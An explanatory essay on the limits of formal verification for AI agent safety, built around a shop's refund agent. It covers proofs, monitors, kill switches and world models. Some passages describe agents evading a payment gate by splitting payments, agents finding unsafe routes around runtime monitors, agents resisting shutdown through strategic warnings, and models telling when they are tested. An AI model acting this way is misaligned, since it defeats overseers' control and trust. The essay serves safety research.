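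One could instead try to write the formula about the model's internal numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their answers, often train a second network to imitate one layer of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable topics, so a person can label them. A rule could then require that no feature labelled "deception" be active when the model writes to a customer.

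Ladner and Althoff's results show that such labels can guarantee little so far. In their main example, the most active features for a request about growing a pathogen have labels about pathogens. After a small rewording that keeps the meaning, the most active features have labels about workplace culture. A safety reviewer who relied on the labels would let the reworded request through. Even after special training, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20. The rewording can also change the model's own computation, so the imitation isn't always at fault.

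An imitation can also pass any test of stability and still be useless. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a network that always activates the same safe features, whatever the real model does. They therefore also verify how closely the imitation matches the model, one layer at a time. Current verifiers can't track a set of inputs through the whole of GPT-2, so the check on each layer starts from internal values that the researchers computed from sample sentences.

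### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to threaten the whole project of verifying a language model. It applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever pay a thief. For any program P, we could build an agent that runs P and pays the thief once P stops. This agent pays the thief if and only if P stops, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

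But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. It is still possible to prove a property of one particular program, as the developers of seL4 did. A regulator wouldn't need a universal method either. It could ask each company for a proof, check it, and refuse a licence to any system without one. Some safe systems would be denied a licence because nobody had found a proof for them, but that may be acceptable at the highest tier.

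The theorem also does not apply to a language model by itself. The model's parameters are fixed, it stores numbers with limited precision, and it can read only a limited number of tokens. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, so a property of its outputs can in principle be decided by running it on all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million, the number of possible inputs is a one followed by five million zeros, which is far too many to test in practice.

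An agent can lose this protection when it gets tools. If it can save notes without limit, read them back and run programs, it can carry out any computation, including the one in Rice's argument. A real disk is finite, but it has too many possible contents for that limit to help, and the agent may be able to rent more storage. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar boundary for their neural agents, whose memories hold exact real numbers. For these agents, questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable, but questions about all future steps are undecidable in general. Even so, they answered the question about all future steps for the agent with the pole.

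Engineers can also design a system so that the important properties are easy to prove. The shop's daily limit holds even if the agent behind the gate can run any program and the rest of its behaviour is undecidable. For the same reason, Rice's theorem doesn't excuse a company from providing a proof about its stop button.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

If verification is too hard for existing networks, one option is to change how developers train them. In certified training, the training program rewards a network for having outputs that a verifier can bound tightly, as well as for correct answers. The competition's difficult image classifiers came from this kind of training:

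| Permitted change to each colour value | Correct on ordinary images | Provably correct after any permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95% of the same kind of images, so the guarantee comes with a considerable loss of accuracy. Checking it can also still take a long time. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish about 5% of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

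Ladner and Althoff had more success with a smaller target, the network that imitates one layer of GPT-2. Retraining it cut the verified limit on its error by about 90%. This makes the imitation more trustworthy but leaves GPT-2 itself as fragile as before.

### Proofs built from explanations

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to prove things about it with less computation. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied single-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest, and that leave out some standard components of language models.

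Suppose the network reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Testing every combination takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. If the network works by attending most to the largest number and then copying it, a proof doesn't need to test every combination. It can compare the attention the network gives to each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of values, check the copying step separately, and bound the effect of anything this explanation leaves out.

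*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program V(θ, E), which takes the network's parameters θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The better the explanation, the tighter the bound and the shorter the calculation. If V is sound, a wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee, for example that the network is right at least 0% of the time, but not a false one.

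The main difficulty is that the explanation leaves out many small effects in real networks that have no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume the worst combination of them. This may be tolerable in a single layer, but over many layers the assumed errors compound until the bound is useless. Jason Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle and suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

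Later work has also been small in scale. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and states its behaviour as claims that a solver can check. The claims cover a finite list of inputs for that task and a chosen set of possible answers.

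A proof that the refund agent correctly handles 99.9% of the emails in some collection would be better than a test result, because it would involve no sampling error. But like a test result, it would offer little protection against a thief who chooses which email to send.

### Replacing the network with code

A more radical proposal is to replace the network with verified code. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could extract the algorithms and knowledge a network has learnt and rewrite them as ordinary code. Another AI system would then search for a proof that the code meets its specification. A proof checker would confirm the result, so people wouldn't need to trust either AI system. The developer would deploy only the code, so nobody would have to prove that it behaves like the network. The paper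 doesn't include a working system.

Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues built a small version, called MIPS, in 2024. It trains a recurrent network on a simple task, such as adding two binary numbers, and then looks for patterns in the network's memory. For addition, the network only has to remember whether to carry a one, so its internal states may fall into two groups. MIPS turns such groups into whole numbers or true-or-false values, finds formulas for how they change, and writes the result as a Python program.

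MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30 but failed 13 that MIPS solved. This was a good result for a method that learnt nothing from human code. But the networks were tiny, and a short program could solve every task. Current language models are far better than GPT-4 at writing code, so extracting such programs from a network now has less practical value.

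Nobody has translated a whole language model into a program this way, and it isn't clear that one short enough to read exists. A network that adds numbers implements one small algorithm, but a model that processes complaints encodes thousands of facts about parcels, excuses and spelling mistakes. An exact translation might consist of billions of special cases. Nobody could read that much code, and there would still be no formula for "understood the complaint correctly".

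*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) offers a different translation, relating transformers to machines that move between states with a numerical weight on each move. Verification methods for these machines already exist. The paper's algorithm is a statistical test of whether two probabilistic models produce the same distribution of outputs, within a chosen tolerance. Such a test might eventually help a shop whose supplier has replaced the language model, but it would provide evidence from samples, not a proof.

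Translating part of the refund agent's job into a program already makes sense. A language model can help write a program that calculates how much the shop owes for a late or damaged order. The shop can check the program against its written policy, prove that the refund never exceeds what the customer paid, and run the program for every refund. The language model would still read the email and decide which order it concerns, so if two customers are named Anna Berg, it could choose the wrong one's order and the program would calculate a refund for that order.

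## What a proof about an agent leaves unproved

A program can meet its specification and still do harm, because the specification may omit something important or the world may differ from what the proof assumed. A proof checker can't detect either kind of mistake.

### Rules with gaps

Rule R1 requires a recorded approval for any payment above 1,000, but an agent can satisfy it by splitting an unapproved refund of 1,200 into two payments of 600. Even an agent that isn't malicious could do this if the gate refuses the original payment and the scaffold passes on the reason, because splitting the payment is an obvious way to complete the refund.

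The shop could limit the total instead:

for every order, the sum of payments without an approval is at most 1,000

This blocks the second 600, but the customer can place two orders and complain about both. A limit per customer fails if she opens a second account. A daily limit on all unapproved payments would work however many accounts she has, but on a busy day it would hold up honest customers too. Each of these rules is about as easy to prove as R2, the daily limit of 10,000, but noticing the gap is harder. An SMT solver would quickly find the trick, but only if someone thought to ask whether a customer can receive more than 1,000 without an approval.

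More careful wording can't fix R5, because the trace doesn't show whether a customer deserves her refund. Under the shop's substitute conditions, such as fewer than three claims a year, some liars will get refunds and some honest customers won't. The proof doesn't estimate how many, so the shop has to investigate a sample. If it investigates 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds that all were deserved, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its refunds are undeserved.

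### Specifications written by language models

When an AI system writes a proof, it often also writes the formal model and the specification. Tolmach and Klaus warn that both can then be wrong without anyone noticing.

One example comes from SysMoBench, a benchmark for writing formal models of real software. Researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a widely used data store, keeps copies of its data consistent. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. The specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. Across leading language models, specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

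The meaning of a specification can also change in translation. Cornish and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving false statements to language models trained to translate mathematics into Lean. One was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. A model called Kimina made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an impossible condition implies anything, so the false statement became a provable theorem. All the specially trained translators made silent corrections of this kind, and the problem was worst in those that translated correct statements best.

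The same thing could happen to R1. If the formal model of the refund agent contained no payments above 1,000, perhaps because the translator had copied an old limit, R1 would hold no matter what the gate did. A reviewer can catch this by asking the solver for a run in which the agent pays 1,200 with an approval. If no such run exists, R1 is only vacuously true.

Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second language model check the first one's work is only a partial safeguard. When language models wrote specifications for Verus, a program verification tool, other language models judging those specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

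Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules based on an exact definition of the programming language. When engineers find a mistake in one of its rules, they can correct every translation that used the rule. An easier check is to run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. This finds some errors but doesn't prove that the two always agree.

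### No guarantee yet for whole tasks

Even with a correct specification, blocking unsafe actions one at a time doesn't make a whole task safe. In an August 2026 survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole plan.

They recommend measuring the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. In the customer-service study, this rate stayed very low despite the monitor because the agents found other unsafe routes. For example, an agent blocked from making a payment of 1,200 could make two payments of 600 instead. In a study of household agents, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, but the guarantees such monitors provide cover only single steps or short sequences.

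No approach in the survey had all five qualities that Dantas and colleagues looked for: rejecting every unsafe plan, accepting every safe one, handling long plans, capturing what people meant by the rules, and leaving the agent able to do its job.

The survey's evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases over ten days in May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38. A single reviewer did the screening, although three authors later repeated it and mostly agreed. They judged 12 of the studies at high risk of bias and only 6 at low risk. On GRADE, medical researchers' scale for rating evidence, seven of the survey's nine main claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", because each depended on one or two studies in narrow domains. The percentages could therefore change a lot. The absence of guarantees for whole tasks is better supported, since a single counterexample would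 have refuted it, but a ten-day search could have missed one.

### Putting the world into the proof

Rules about tool calls don't cover what the calls do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to include those effects. The 17 contributors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro, who proposed replacing neural networks with verified code. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

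- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can inspect.

The evidence may be a proof that covers all inputs, a proven limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

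Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to Level 5, where no world model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof of R1 for the gate comes close to Level 5 because it holds whatever customers write. A claim about undeserved refunds needs a model of the customers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate.

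Their alternative is to include in the world model a set of things each person might do, and to require the verifier to show that the system is safe for all of them. A model checker can treat a language model's output the same way. For R5 the method fails, because the set includes a customer lying convincingly. The shop could assume that at most 2% of claims are false, but its guarantee would then depend on a number that no proof supports.

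Specifications have a similar scale. R1 belongs to Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. At Level 4, a formula can use a neural network to decide whether a concept such as "deserving" applies. The verifier could then prove that the agent pays only customers whom the network classifies as deserving, but the network might classify a customer with a well-forged photograph as deserving.

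There is also a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. It should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the shop's model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, the guarantee for a year is about 69%. Raising it to 99% would require a daily chance of error of about 1 in 36,000. The shop would have to estimate ε from experience, which is a poor guide if a thief is looking for situations that the model gets wrong.

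Some critics think the world is too complex to model well enough for a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need a good model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a dangerous plan has to work only once, and the AI system can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every course of events. Their better reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

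### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which AI systems would help experts build a mathematical model of, for instance, an electricity grid, and would search for proofs about it. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system run the grid only with a proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create a scientific consensus for using frontier AI only with such guarantees.

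ARIA has since dropped large parts of the plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Anyone who can download such a model can run it without a gatekeeper.

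Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists an active project at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

This makes it less likely that ARIA will soon show an AI system running critical infrastructure within a proven limit on risk, though it doesn't refute the idea of a gatekeeper. Such a demonstration would have been valuable evidence for a requirement like RT3.

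### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon prove strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't cause a failure in the software on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof didn't cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software might have reduced the failure rate to roughly 40%.

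Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon supply the models and measurements.

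Ammann argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the danger starts at 60. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable. It also covers only infection, and DNA can be dangerous in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin.

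In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro offers a simpler solution for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else. This replaces an impossible proof about human bodies with a manageable proof that the machine refuses unlisted sequences. The proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement, so the machine would still make a dangerous sequence if it were on the list.

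Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. The guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when that model is wrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, therefore goes too far when he says monitoring would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee". Still, detection helps only if there is time to react and something safe to fall back on. The refund agent can stop making payments, but the shop may not be able to recover a payment that a thief has already withdrawn.

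Dickson overstates what some of his opponents claim. He presents them as hoping for failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven limit on the probability of harm. The two sides are closer on systems that use ordinary language than their tone suggests. Ammann, one of the approach's leading supporters, considers it well suited to electricity grids and supply chains but not to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. This concession is significant because an RT3 system would probably work largely through language.

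### Bugs in verified systems

Software with a machine-checked proof can still fail if the proof's assumptions are wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the protocols that the computers used to coordinate, where unverified systems often have serious faults.

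Most of the bugs occurred where verified code met the ordinary software around it, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. One system assumed that the network never delivered the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. In another, faulty code for packaging requests let a client insert extra commands. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

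The proof of R2 for the shop's gate similarly assumes that the bank makes each payment at most once. If the bank's confirmation gets lost and the scaffold sends a payment of 900 again, the bank may pay 1,800 while the gate counts 900. The shop should therefore test what happens when messages get lost or arrive twice, and give every payment a number that lets the bank recognise a repeat.

Ammann points to an American military research programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

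### What an authority would have to check

Under RT3, national authorities would have to certify the company's proof. Rerunning the proof checker would be the easiest part. *Accountable partial understanding*, a 2026 paper on the security of agents, lists what a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions and a match with the deployed system. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it should.

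People have to check the specification for gaps, such as the two payments of 600, and look for theorems that hold only because nothing can happen. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI writes more of the proofs, so these checks may take up most of an authority's time.

Each assumption needs its own evidence. If the proof of R1 assumes that only managers can record approvals, an inspector should examine the access settings. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which makes an unproved step easy to spot. But an assumption built into the model's definitions, such as that the bank never pays twice, won't appear in that list.

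The proof checker could also have a bug and accept an invalid proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists tool qualification among its criteria for good formal evidence. An authority can reduce this risk by running the proof through a second checker written by a different team. This is practical for Lean proofs but not yet for most results about neural networks.

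Finally, the authority has to know that the proof applies to the system people are using. Dickson asks how anyone could tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. With an online service, the customer can't see the machine at all. He concludes that proofs would have to come with intensive, continuous physical inspections.

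Some cheaper checks rely on software. An authority could compile the approved code itself and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the program on the shop's server. Some processors can report which program they are running, although the authority then has to trust the processor's maker. Ammann mentions confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the secrets behind it, but says both need more work before they suit this purpose. Checking one small gate is fairly simple, but it would be much harder to establish that thousands of chips in several countries run only the approved system.

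### Which proofs survive an update

The Future of Life Institute requires a proof before deployment but doesn't say what should happen when a company changes the system afterwards. Companies change agents often, and different kinds of evidence survive different changes:

| Change | Proofs about the gate and workflow | Proofs about the language model | Tests and measured error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
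| New language model | Still valid | Start again | Repeat |
| New prompt | Still valid | Valid only if they cover every prompt | Repeat |
| New tool | Look for new ways to cause the same harm | Valid only if they cover every prompt | Repeat |
| New policy rule | Run the proof again | Still valid | Repeat |
| Bank changes its payment service | Check the assumptions again | Still valid | Repeat |

A gate proof survives a new language model only if the gate, unlike VeriGuard's, doesn't rely on a language model for facts.

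The risk of adding a new tool is easy to underestimate. Suppose the shop lets its agent send gift vouchers. R1 and R2 cover only calls to `pay`, so both theorems would remain true even if the agent gave away 50,000 in vouchers. The prompt also changes, because the scaffold has to tell the model about the new tool.

An agent that can write programs may create new tools for itself during a run, and no authority could review each one. The authority could instead certify a boundary on the agent's permissions, like the one in NVIDIA's OpenShell, and review only the changes that cross that boundary. The company would still have to repeat its tests.

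### The four properties RT3 names

The Future of Life Institute names four properties that the proof for an RT3 system must include. Part of each is provable today, but only for certain components:

| Required property | What can be proved today | For which component | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No crashes or memory errors on inputs up to a fixed size; secrecy of messages | Software libraries, a messaging protocol, a small operating-system core | Faulty hardware, stolen passwords, dishonest staff and unverified software |
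| Controllability | No forbidden tool call gets through; a stalled case goes to a person | Policy gate and workflow | Harm through permitted calls or through text; whether the agent does what people meant |
| Non-removable kill switch | No tool call goes through after a stop; no permitted call can disable the switch | Gate and stop button | Copies elsewhere, actions already under way, and attempts to avoid a stop |
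| Robustness to malicious use | Untrusted text can't change a protected value or add a step to a fixed plan | Data tracking in the scaffold | Authorised users with bad intentions; dangerous advice |

The strongest evidence for formal verification comes from cybersecurity, where Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries and Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal concern software that people already use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that formal verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure a large share of the vulnerable components. A company could verify the software that guards its language model against theft, but an employee with a valid password might still be able to copy the model.

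To prove that an agent is controllable, a company would first have to define "controllable". If it means that the agent can't make certain tool calls without permission, a gate on those calls is enough. If it means that the agent reliably does what its operators want, the specification would have to capture their wishes for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

Malicious use can come from outsiders or from customers. Data labels can stop a thief's email from changing the account number, but they don't stop a customer from getting instructions for making a poison, because the customer's request is supposed to determine the answer. The same chemical facts may help a doctor treat a patient or a murderer kill someone, so a formula defined only over the text has the same problem as R5.

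The kill switch requirement can mean that the switch works or that the agent can't remove it. For the refund agent, the first claim can be a short safety property of the gate. To prove the second, the shop also has to show that no permitted call can change the gate's program, its settings or the record that someone pressed stop. A switch that cuts the power adds assumptions about hardware, such as that its contacts haven't welded together and that no backup battery takes over. A working switch still can't recall a payment the bank has already made.

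The institute also wants proof that the agent never resists being switched off. An agent can resist before anyone tries to switch it off, using only actions it is allowed to take. Suppose the refund agent writes to the manager that stopping it now would delay 300 refunds. The same message could be useful information or an attempt to stay in operation.

Under one possible definition, the agent resists being stopped if it writes the warning when that could affect the decision to stop it, but not in an otherwise identical situation where it couldn't. But an honest assistant might also keep quiet when a warning would be useless, so the definition would condemn some good behaviour. Proving even this flawed property would require proving something about the language model for every possible input, which current methods can't do for networks of that size. The gate can ensure that tool calls fail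 once the manager presses the button, but the decision to press it is outside the gate's control.

Testing doesn't easily cover what a proof leaves out. The 2025 Singapore Consensus described a role for proofs about code, scaffolds and containment, but no strong assurance yet about how frontier systems behave. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, calls AI capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Its research priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and better ways to confine agents and intervene while they run.
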